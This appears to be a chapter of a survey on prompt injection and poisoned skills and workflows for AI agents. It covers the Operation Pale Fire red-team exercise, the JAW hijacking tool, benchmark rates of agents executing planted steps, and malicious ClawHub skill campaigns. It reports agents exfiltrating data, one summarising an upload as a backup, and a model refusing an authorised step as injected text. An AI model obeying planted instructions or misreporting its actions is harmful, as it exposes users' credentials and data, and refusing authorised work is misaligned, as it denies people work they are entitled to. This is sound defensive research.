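| Remedy | Limit what outside text can make the agent do, and remove the material | Restore a trusted version or remove the workflow, and check steps against the user's own rules |

Persistence and reach distinguish the two attacks less clearly than the other rows do. A malicious web page can stay online for years, and an agent that visits it every Friday will read the same injection each time. A popular page may also reach far more people than an obscure skill. The point of entry and the authority of the text are more dependable differences, and they largely determine which remedy will work.

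### Operation Pale Fire

In an exercise called Operation Pale Fire, Block's security staff attacked goose through calendar entries and then recipes. They wanted to find out whether an attacker could use the agent to get into an employee's computer. They first looked for extensions that bring outside material into goose's context window, and chose the Google Calendar extension, which lets employees ask about that day's schedule.

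Outsiders could send invitations that appeared on an employee's main calendar without an accompanying email. The team put an injection in an event's description to make goose check for a supposed update to the calendar extension. The check would actually contact the team's server and run a program that imitated data-stealing malware. The injection had to be long because models had become good at keeping to their task. Anyone who opened the event would have noticed it, so the team hid it in invisible characters.

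They sent the invitations at eight in the morning for a meeting at nine, with a message encouraging people to ask goose about their calendar. Google's limits allowed about 50 invitations a day. After roughly five days, no agent had contacted the server.

Block gives several possible reasons. Its employees could choose among many models, and their context windows varied with the tools they had connected and how full their calendars were. The calendar extension also received a complete update during the campaign. Afterwards it often requested the wrong dates and didn't retrieve the malicious event, so those attempts failed because the model never read the injection.

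The team then tried recipes because they expected text in the system prompt to work more consistently across models. When a user opened a recipe's link, goose loaded the instructions without showing much of them. The team wrote a recipe that would download and run the same program, hid the malicious part in invisible characters again, and put the link in new calendar invitations.

This time the invitations included a video meeting, which the attackers attended. They presented slides as if leading an internal training session, then walked the participants through running the recipe. The server received several requests, but the program never ran because the team had made a typo in the injection.

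They corrected it and kept sending invitations, but the daily limit was still a problem. So they also contacted goose's developers through public channels, claiming to have found a fault in how recipes displayed Arabic text. One of the attackers knew enough about right-to-left text to make the report convincing. While investigating the report, an employee opened and ran the recipe, which downloaded the program and compromised their laptop. Block's detection staff noticed the unusual activity soon afterwards and isolated the laptop.

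The campaigns differed in too many other ways to show that recipes are a more effective route than calendar entries. The calendar campaign relied on people asking goose an ordinary question, and Block doesn't say how many did. In the training session, somebody guided the participants through each step. The developer whose laptop was compromised had a professional reason to run the file. The attackers could also learn from their mistakes between the three campaigns, and one broken extension and one typing error each had a large effect on the results.

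A fairer comparison would put the same instruction into a calendar entry and a recipe, give both to the same models with the same tools, and repeat each run many times. Operation Pale Fire does show that a poisoned recipe can compromise a real employee at a company that was already testing for such attacks. In that operation, the calendar attack only needed the victim to ask a routine question, whereas the recipe attack needed someone to persuade the victim to run a file.

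Block addressed the two routes separately. Its calendars now hide invitations from outsiders until the employee has acknowledged them, unless the sender is already known. For recipes, goose now shows the user a new recipe's instructions. This gives them a chance to refuse a poisoned recipe, but it only helps if they read the text and recognise the harmful step. Goose also now removes the type of invisible character that the team had used. Block also added an early version of a prompt-injection detector to goose and improved its monitoring of what agents do on employees' machines.

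### When one attack involves the other

An attacker can also misuse a workflow without changing it. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies automated workflows on GitHub and n8n that include an AI agent, for example to sort a software project's bug reports. In the attacks it covers, the workflow's maintainer is honest, and the attacker is an outsider who can only do what any member of the public can, such as post a comment. The attacker tries to make the agent leak credentials or take other unauthorised actions.

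The team built a program called JAW to find workflows where this was possible. It first works out whether an outsider's comment can start the agent, and under what conditions. It then runs a copy of the workflow with fake credentials, traces how the comment reaches the model's prompt, and tests what the agent's tools allow. Finally, a language model writes a malicious comment and revises it after each failure until the attack succeeds or the program reaches its limit.

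Fendley and colleagues examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 n8n templates, and found that they could hijack 4,174 of the workflows and eight of the templates. Most of the GitHub workflows probably contained no agent, so these figures don't give the share of agent workflows at risk. The vulnerable workflows used 15 shared components, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so fixing one component can protect many projects.

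The official Gemini component already had some of the usual protections. It placed the comment in a separate section of the prompt, labelled that section as untrusted, and limited the agent to a short list of commands. JAW still found a comment that made the agent reveal credentials using only permitted commands. Google has since fixed the fault.

This is prompt injection, because the workflow file is intact and the harmful instruction is in a comment that the agent reads. Replacing the file with a clean copy would therefore not help. Fendley and colleagues recommend requiring an authorised person to start the agent or approve outside input, giving it only the credentials the job needs, and restricting where it can send or publish data. The maintainer may have to edit the workflow to make these changes, but only to correct a weakness in its design. The workflow would be poisoned if somebody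 had deliberately written it so that their own comments could control it later.

Injection can also turn into poisoning. Suppose a receipt contains an instruction to change the approval limit in the expense skill, and the agent has permission to edit its own skill folder. The attack starts as a prompt injection, but if the agent makes the change, every later run follows a poisoned workflow, even if all the new receipts are clean. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described a similar kind of persistence, in which an injection is copied into a model's memory and survives into later sessions. An agent that writes procedures from its own experience could save the change without being explicitly told to edit a file.

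The office then needs to restore the skill, because deleting the receipt leaves the new limit in place. It also needs to stop the agent from editing the skill during an expense run, or the agent could change it again when the next malicious receipt arrives.

A poisoned workflow can also affect sessions that don't use it. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init, which they collected from public sources, that added a command to the agent's settings. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never selected the skill again.

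## Whether agents carry out planted steps

In tests from 2026, agents carried out from about 2% to more than 80% of the planted steps in their skills. Part of that range comes from differences between models and harnesses. The rest comes from how the researchers counted, especially where in the process they started counting.

### Where a planted step can sit

The description is the most exposed place because the model sees it in every session, whereas the model sees a step in the body of SKILL.md only after the agent selects the skill. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz and colleagues found that moving a planted line within the file changed its success rate more than changing the user's task did.

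Code examples and configuration templates are a third place to plant harmful steps, and they don't require the attacker to write an instruction. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested skills whose sample code did something harmful alongside its stated job. An agent that treats the sample as the recommended method copies both parts into its own program and runs it. With a template, the harm may come later, when somebody uses the settings the agent produced.

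The attacker can also use a bundled script, which the agent may run without reading, or a page or reference file that the instructions tell the agent to open. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists the text that a skill's script prints while running as another route, because the model reads that too.

Planted steps seem to succeed more often as scripts than as plain text. In *Skill-Inject*, steps whose harm depends on context succeeded 71.8% of the time through a script and 53.8% as plain text. For plainly harmful steps, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The model often had not checked the script before running it. Guo and colleagues saw a similar difference when they tested candidates for their benchmark of malicious skills on a real agent in a sandbox. Planted code worked in 94.5% of cases and planted instructions in 75.8%. However, the team was revising candidates until they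 worked, so these rates don't describe a typical attack.

Many attacks plant content in several places at once, such as a skill's text and its supporting files. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed the supporting files from 60 test cases and left only what the skill's text could express. Attacks succeeded far less often when they had depended on a file running or holding information. The drop was smaller when the files had only delivered or reinforced the message.

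### From the file to the action

For a step in the body of a skill to cause harm, the agent has to do four things:

1. Select the skill.
2. Reach the planted step, by reading the text or running the script that contains it.
3. Treat the step as part of the job.
4. Have the tools, network access and permission to carry it out.

The probability of harm is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the stage before:

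P(harm) = P(select) × P(reach) × P(accept) × P(act)

With invented values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of harm is about 22%. An experiment that loads the skill in advance and allows every action sets the first and last values to 1, so it would give a figure of 40% for the same agent and skill. Qu and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent has already loaded the skill.

An attacker can skip a stage of the attack by planting a step in certain places. A step in a workflow's description can take effect even if the agent never selects that workflow. If the step is in a script, the agent only has to agree to run the script, and may never consider what the script does.

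Whether an agent carries out a planted step depends partly on how the harness asks for permission. In an October 2025 demonstration, Schmotz and colleagues altered Anthropic's presentation-editing skill so that it also ran a supposed backup script, which uploaded the finished file to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. When it asked for permission to run a Python command, they chose the option to allow such commands without being asked again. The upload was also a Python command, so it usually went ahead without another prompt, and Claude's closing summary described it as a backup.

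The same skill failed in the web version of Claude because network rules blocked the upload. The researchers got around this by having Claude include a link in its answer that would leak a password from the slides if the user opened it. They didn't measure success rates, so the demonstration shows only that both routes were possible with the agents of that time.

### What the experiments counted

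Four benchmarks from 2026 provide most of the figures. They differ a good deal in what they count as a successful attack.

| Study | Test cases | What counts as success | Whether the action ran | Confirmation prompts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, February | 82 plainly harmful steps; 139 pairings of a context-dependent step with a job | A judge model finds evidence of the step in the command history, files or network records | Yes, in a container | No condition with a person answering them | No agent runs with clean skills |
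| Qu and colleagues, April | 1,070 skills, built from 81 hand-made seeds in 15 categories | The agent writes the harmful code ("bypass"), with or without running it | Counted separately | A stop by the harness's permission checks counts as a refusal | Plain instructions in place of poisoned examples; no clean skills |
| Zhuang and colleagues, May | 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks | A sign of harm fixed in advance; a judge model decides unclear cases | Yes, in a sandbox with fake destinations and credentials | The benchmark replaced the part of each product that executes actions | Harmless tasks, to count needless refusals |
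| Jin and colleagues, May | 155 cases from 47 jobs | A program finds a specific trace in the files and logs | Yes, in a test environment | No condition with a person answering them | Clean versions of 60 cases, compared on task completion |

None of these controls measures how often the harmful result would occur without the planted step. That rate hardly matters when an agent uploads to an address that appears only in the planted text, because it won't do that by chance. It matters more when an agent deletes a file or gives a slanted recommendation, since it can do either by mistake.

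Jin and colleagues also ran tasks without the attack, which shows whether it interferes with the job. GPT-5.4 in Codex fully completed 50.0% of these clean tasks and 31.7% of the attacked ones. But some attacks succeeded in runs that also fully completed the job, so a user can't take a finished job as a sign that nothing went wrong.

Qu and colleagues ran a plain-instruction control on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and none of the 1,070 instructions worked. The poisoned examples ran in 25 cases. The control used blunt commands to perform an action, whereas the better-fitted sentences in *Skill-Inject* often succeeded, though on slightly older models. The control result therefore doesn't establish that planted instructions have stopped working.

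### How often agents complied

*Skill-Inject* mostly tested models from 2025, so its rates are dated. The plainly harmful steps it planted included deleting all of a user's files or encrypting them for ransom. In single runs, Schmotz and colleagues measured success rates of 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% for Opus 4.5, 18.3% for GPT-5.2, 62.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku's low rate may partly reflect weaker ability. In the tests with context-dependent steps, it also completed fewer of the users' own tasks than the other Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which completed 96.1%.

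In Jin and colleagues' tests of newer models, attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at 15.5%. The rate was 41.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 44.5% for GPT-5.4, a difference of only four cases out of 155. It was 49.7% for Kimi K2.5 in its maker's own agent and 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. Opus 4.6 completed about as many of the ordinary tasks as GPT-5.5 did, so its resistance apparently didn't come from doing less.

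The harness made a difference for some models. GLM-5.1's rate was 50.3% in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7's was about 34% in both. From the records of successful attacks, Jin and colleagues judged that failures more often occurred early in Codex, when the agent adopted a misleading instruction, and later in Claude Code, when it was executing the task or writing the output.

Qu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by agent and model. The table below includes OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that relied on the model's own caution in these tests.

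| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran the harmful code | Ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
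| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

These percentages count every technical error as a failed attack, which distorts two of the rows. Excluding the errors, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the harmful code in 273 of 380 cases, or 72%, and GPT-5.4 in Codex ran it in 41 of 417, or about 10%. The excluded cases may differ from the rest, so these corrections are rough.

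The difference between writing and running harmful code also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Qu and colleagues argue that the harness hardly matters for a cautious model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet 4.6 refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Yet Sonnet ran the code from 25 skills in Claude Code and from 115 in OpenHands. If these figures are right, Sonnet must have written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it in most of the extra cases. Claude Code was apparently stopping many attacks at the last stage, after the model had accepted them.

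The "refused" category has a similar problem, since it includes runs that the harness stopped. In one example, GLM-4.7 said it couldn't continue without permission to read the input file, and also noticed that the skill didn't do what its description claimed. It's hard to tell how much of that refusal came from the model's judgement.

Agents carry out planted steps comparatively often when the steps look like routine setup. Of Sonnet's 25 executions in Claude Code, 18 involved configuration or software package sources. Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its code, and it changed where the computer looks for Python packages. Zhuang and colleagues also found high success rates for changes to system settings, lasting configuration and tool connections.

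Jin and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Attacks through misleading context succeeded in 58.7% of cases on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that redirected a program or its runtime. The studies sort their cases differently, so their results may not conflict. An agent could easily reject a tampered program but accept a settings file that looks normal.

### Steps the agent never reached

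A harmless run doesn't necessarily mean the agent recognised the attack. Zhuang and colleagues count a run as blocked only if the agent reached the malicious part and something explicitly stopped or neutralised it. They separately categorise runs that never reached the trigger and runs that show neither harm nor a block.

Several models also ran both with a bare set of tools and inside a full agent. With the bare tools, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17 of the 91 attacks and blocked 30. In Claude Code, it carried out 33 and blocked 56. Both counts rose, so whether Claude Code made the model safer or more dangerous depends on which count is used.

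Most of the change seems to come from agents reaching more of the planted steps. Among runs that ended in either harm or an explicit block, Sonnet carried out the attack in 36% with the bare tools and 37% in Claude Code. Claude Haiku's share was 96% in both, although its successful attacks rose from 27 to 72. More than half of Haiku's runs with the bare tools were inconclusive, so that comparison is less reliable. On these numbers, a model in a more capable harness follows the skill more thoroughly but is about as likely to carry out the planted steps it reaches.

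Kimi K2.6 carried out the most planted steps, 75 of 91, followed by GLM 5.1 with 73, both using the bare tools. GPT-5.3 Codex carried out 55 with the bare tools and 54 in the Codex program. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to refuse any of the 50 harmless tasks. It refused 5 with the bare tools and none in Claude Code.

*SkillHarm*, a benchmark of 879 attack samples across 71 skills, supports the same reading. Attacks succeeded up to 86.3% of the time, and up to 69.3% for those in which a harmless first run alters the skill and a later run does the damage. Many apparent failures occurred because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file. Such an agent could still cause the harm if a slightly different request led it to open that file.

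### Why the sentence alone can't settle it

The model may receive the same words whether the outside address for the payment file belongs to the company's accountants or to a thief.

If nothing else in its context differs, the model will carry out the step with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. It helps the thief with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the accountants with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so training the model to be more cautious lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. Reducing both requires information from outside the sentence, such as who owns the address, what the user has agreed to, or what the company allows.

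The company policies in *Skill-Inject* supplied such information, and Schmotz and colleagues also tested the same steps without a policy. The last column below is the rate under permission minus the rate under the warning. A model that followed the policy perfectly would score 100 points, and one that ignored it would score about zero.

| Model | No policy | Permitted | Warned against | Difference |
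|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 |

None of the 11 models in the full results scored above 30. (The paper's text gives higher rates without a policy, from 41% to 79%, than its own table, where they run from 8.6% to 67.6%. The figures here follow the table.)

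The strangest result came from Opus 4.5, which carried out the step less often when the company had authorised it than when the company had warned against it. In one run it finished the user's job but refused the authorised step, describing the company's policy as injected malicious text. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that the explicit authorisation made the model more suspicious. Its 1.4% rate of carrying out the authorised step would look excellent in a benchmark that contained only attacks, but in an office it would mean that the agent almost never sent the accountants a file they were waiting for.

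The two policies weren't equally specific, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In the backup example, the permission named the exact address, but the warning only covered transfers to unapproved destinations or without proper logging, so the agent had to work out that nobody had approved the address. A list of approved addresses might have produced a larger difference between the results under the two policies.

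Jin and colleagues gave Codex general written guidance on what to trust, which reduced successful attacks but also the number of tasks it completed. They separately added runtime guardrails to Claude Code, which blocked several risky actions but did not lower the overall success rate of the attacks.

A user's standing preferences are part of the context too. Zhuang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code the profile of a solo developer who wants no confirmation questions and has approved destructive commands in advance. With this profile, blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52 and successful attacks fell from 33 to 31, but differences this small could easily come from ordinary variation between runs. They take the drop in blocked attacks as evidence that such preferences weaken an agent's defences, although fewer attacks succeeded as well.

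## Malicious workflows in public registries

Researchers wrote the malicious steps in those experiments, but by the start of February 2026 criminals were publishing their own, most visibly on ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

### ClawHavoc

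Several teams noticed the first large campaign within days of each other. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, a community that tracks malicious software packages, published a report on 1 February and updated it over the next two days. He counted 386 malicious skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. The skills in both reports led to the same server, so the two teams were almost certainly describing one operation.

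A typical ClawHavoc skill offered to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its professional-looking documentation listed a helper program under "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download an archive that was password-protected to stop antivirus scanners from inspecting it. Mac users had to copy a script from a website into the terminal, where it downloaded the malware. The request looked routine because many legitimate skills also need another program.

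The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, keys that give access to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture any credentials on the machine, including those the agent used. Koi established this by examining the malware, but doesn't report how much the attackers stole or from whom.

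*From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported on 2 February that one account, hightower6eu, had published at least 314 of the malicious skills. VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills by then. No antivirus engine flagged the account's "Yahoo Finance" skill, because the package contained almost no code. The skill told people to download the harmful program from elsewhere, so VirusTotal described the workflow itself as the malware.

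ClawHavoc was workflow poisoning in the strict sense if an agent with terminal access ran the prerequisite script while setting up the skill. McCarty compared the attack to ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a command. That comparison fits cases where the user pasted the script into the terminal. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal measured how often each happened.

Some of the six skills outside the main campaign are clearer examples. Two of them searched the betting site Polymarket and seemed to work, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A supposed weather tool read the file containing OpenClaw's credentials and sent it to an outside address. In these cases the user didn't have to install anything extra, and using the skill as intended caused the harm.

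McCarty contacted OpenClaw's team several times. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, replied that he had too much to do to address the problem. Soon afterwards, however, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub would approve harmless skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones, and rescan all skills daily.

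### Five skills that passed the screening

Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when this screening was in place. The team found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

Two malicious skills on ClawHub posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts. They appeared on 17 May and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and different malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A month earlier, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) had described ClawHub's checks as effective against attacks like ClawHavoc that put the malicious command in the documentation.

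A third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server. Its author had padded one file to 22 megabytes, and many scanners skip files that large. The security company JFrog had publicly identified this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The other two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, advised users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the links there, which carried the publisher's referral codes. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill. The second, letssendit, made agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool to buy a new token. The operator bought first at the lowest price and could then sell to outsiders who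 mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

A virus scanner would find little to flag in either of these, since fetching a list and making a payment are ordinary actions. Both are harmful because the user expects impartial advice or a fair share of a purchase and gets something else.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills remained. The five skills do show that a pattern security companies had publicised in February could still pass the checks in May.

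### What "malicious" has meant in the counts

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 46.8%. Most of the spread arises because the estimates count different things, often conflated in headlines: skills that a scanner has flagged, skills with a security flaw, skills that someone has confirmed to be malicious, and skills that victims have run.

The highest figures are for flagged skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners had labelled 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious or malicious. The share flagged depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners each examined, at least one scanner flagged 31%, but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%).

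A scanner can also flag a legitimate skill because of its subject matter. *SkillsMetric* (2026) applied its own scoring program to the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%. When the researchers read the skills with the highest scores, most were legitimate security tools, which naturally mention passwords, commands and network connections.

A skill can be insecure even if its author means no harm. An author might, for example, leave a password in the file or have the agent read unvetted web pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and found at least one flaw in 1,467 (36.8%) and a critical issue in 534 (13.4%). They manually confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. But the headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) described the 1,467 flawed skills as "1467 Malicious Payloads". It also reported prompt injection in 36% of skills, whereas the technical report's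 prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of those on ClawHub.

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compared the declared behavior of 49,943 skills on OpenClaw's registry with what their code and instructions did, and found 250,706 mismatches. A classifier sorted 163,754 of these by cause, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight, such as documentation errors, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These percentages are shares of mismatches, and one skill can have many. Of the skills, 5.0% had a multi-step attack pattern, such as reading a password and then transmitting it, and another 16.8% had a single adversarial mismatch. Unit 42 calls the flagged skills candidates for review, because nobody had run them to confirm the classifier's predictions.

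*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) used the strictest test and reported the lowest figure, confirming malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%). This is best read as a minimum, since a skill that waits for a particular date or type of file may do nothing wrong during testing.

Two of the largest counts include skills that were flagged but not confirmed as malicious. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) covers almost 900,000 skills that the security company scanned from March to May. ESET considered more than 25,000 suspicious and blocked over 3,000 as malicious. The blocked skills included tools for testing a company's defences, which have legitimate uses, and a video-scoring skill that loaded the user's API key for an apparently genuine purpose. ESET blocked the video-scoring skill because its author could later change it to steal the key.

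VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills that VirusTotal had received. The analysis classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious. These skills aren't a random sample of any registry, because people often send VirusTotal files they already suspect. A few of the skills were demonstrations with harmless payloads.

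The analysis is better evidence of what malicious skills are like than of how common they are. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only instructions in ordinary language. One skill for writing sales emails ended by telling the agent to blind-copy every email to an outside address, along with the user's research spreadsheet. This is nearly the same as the line that copies the office's payment file to a stranger. Only 90 of the 6,637 skills hid the instruction from someone viewing the file normally. A careful reader could have seen it in most of the others, though its author may have worded it to look routine.

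| Source | Date | Where the skills came from | Sample | What the source counted | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 skills | 341 malicious (11.9%) | Koi's researcher, one by one |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 skills | 824 malicious (under 8%) | Koi |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Up to 3 February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 skills | 76 malicious (1.9%); 534 with a critical issue (13.4%); 1,467 with any flaw (36.8%) | Snyk's staff for the 76; a scanner for the rest |
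| Liu and colleagues | February 2026 | Public registries | 98,380 skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) | The researchers, from the skills' behaviour |
| Unit 42 | Early 2026 | OpenClaw's registry | 49,943 skills; 163,754 classified mismatches | 18.9% of mismatches adversarial, 81.1% oversight | Nobody; a classifier's prediction |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | About March 2026 | ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory | Skills with a scanner label | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% labelled | Nobody; the marketplaces' scanners |
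| ESET | March to May 2026 | Popular repositories | Almost 900,000 skills | Over 3,000 blocked as malicious (0.3%); over 25,000 suspicious (2.8%) | ESET, by its own criteria |
| VirusTotal | October 2026 | Skills sent to VirusTotal | 35,878 skills | 6,637 malicious (18.5%) | VirusTotal's analysis system |

### Different answers for one registry

Estimates differ even for ClawHub alone in the first week of February. Koi found 11.9% of skills malicious, while Snyk confirmed 1.9%. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reported that around 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, classified 49 (1.9%) as likely to be malicious.

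Snyk's figure is low mainly because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. Their sample was larger than Koi's and covered everything ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, so it probably contained most of the 341 skills on Koi's list. Those 341 alone would be 8.6% of Snyk's 3,984. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads, the sort of step ClawHavoc used, flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, which is close to Koi's result. For that week, about 12% is therefore more believable than 1.9%.

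That percentage was out of date two weeks later. By 16 February Koi had more than doubled its count to 824, but ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Later papers often pair a count of malicious skills with a percentage that doesn't match it. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, gives over 800 malicious skills as roughly 20% of the registry. *SkillGate* (2026) also gives roughly 20%, but for 1,184 malicious packages.

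Bulk uploading makes all these counts hard to interpret. Koi's list contains dozens of skills whose names differ only in a few random characters at the end, and Koi sorts the 341 skills into only four groups by method. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count a skill again each time an attacker republishes it under another name or account, and they found that one party had automatically generated more than 40 similar skills. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues collected for their benchmark, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. They take this as a sign that the data reflect a few large campaigns more than the range of possible attacks.

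One author can upload many copies of a malicious skill, so if 12% of a registry's skills are malicious, that doesn't mean 12% of its authors are criminals. Each copy still increases the risk to users because it is another search result that somebody might install.

Between March and May, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, which Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported as a significant rise. But ESET had also increased the number of skills it scanned from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to 2.8%. We can't infer much about what attackers were doing from either the count or the shares, since both depend on which collections ESET added.

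Many such collections consist largely of skill files on GitHub that few people have ever installed. This probably explains much of the gap between ESET's 0.3% and Koi's 11.9%, because the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded their skills to ClawHub, where OpenClaw users went to find skills.

### Checking the scanners' labels

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most of the marketplaces' labels were false alarms, and tested this by examining the projects that contained the flagged skills. They drew 3,000 pairs of a skill and its GitHub repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based classifier had rated as serious risks. They were able to download the repository for 2,887 of these pairs.

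A language model then read parts of each repository and judged whether the project matched the skill's stated purpose and whether anything in it looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, involved a repository that looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the repositories by hand and considered all benign.

The 0.52% figure can't replace the 46.8% for ClawHub, because the team left ClawHub out of this check. ClawHub has the highest rate of labels and the best-documented campaign, but its skills don't come with a GitHub repository. The hand review was also small. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have contained none about one time in twenty.

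The check can also miss a poisoned skill if an attacker puts it in a repository of otherwise legitimate code or takes over an abandoned repository. For example, an expense workflow with its approval step removed would fit well in a repository of accounting tools. The result is good evidence that scanners outside ClawHub raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that any individual skill is safe.

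*Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026) identifies a gap that affects nearly all of this work. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier study had measured malicious intent and dangerous capabilities separately for the same set of skills. Without both measurements, a high rate of flagged skills could mean that there are many malicious authors or that many honest authors write powerful skills.

### Who does the counting

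Most of the organisations in the table sell security products. Koi introduced a scanner for OpenClaw in its ClawHavoc post, and Snyk and ESET direct readers to their own tools. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, now lists Koi's software among its products, so Koi and Unit 42 no longer have separate commercial interests.

All of these companies benefit if readers are worried, and Snyk's headline shows how that incentive can make a number look more alarming. But ESET also sells security software, and its estimate of 0.3% is among the lowest. Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, which let others check them, and OpenSourceMalware found the same campaign independently. The evidence for ClawHavoc's existence and approximate size therefore comes from more than one company.

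### Downloads and victims

The skills from hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads in total, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about 22 for each of the 314 skills VirusTotal counted. The number of people affected could be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person may download several skills or the same one twice. Researchers who audit a registry also download its contents, and Holzbauer and colleagues fetched 16,755 skills from ClawHub.

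Attackers can also inflate download counts. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this with his own skill, which contained a proof-of-concept backdoor. He artificially raised its download count, and many real users then installed it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills. Despite the headline, this figure is not a count of victims.

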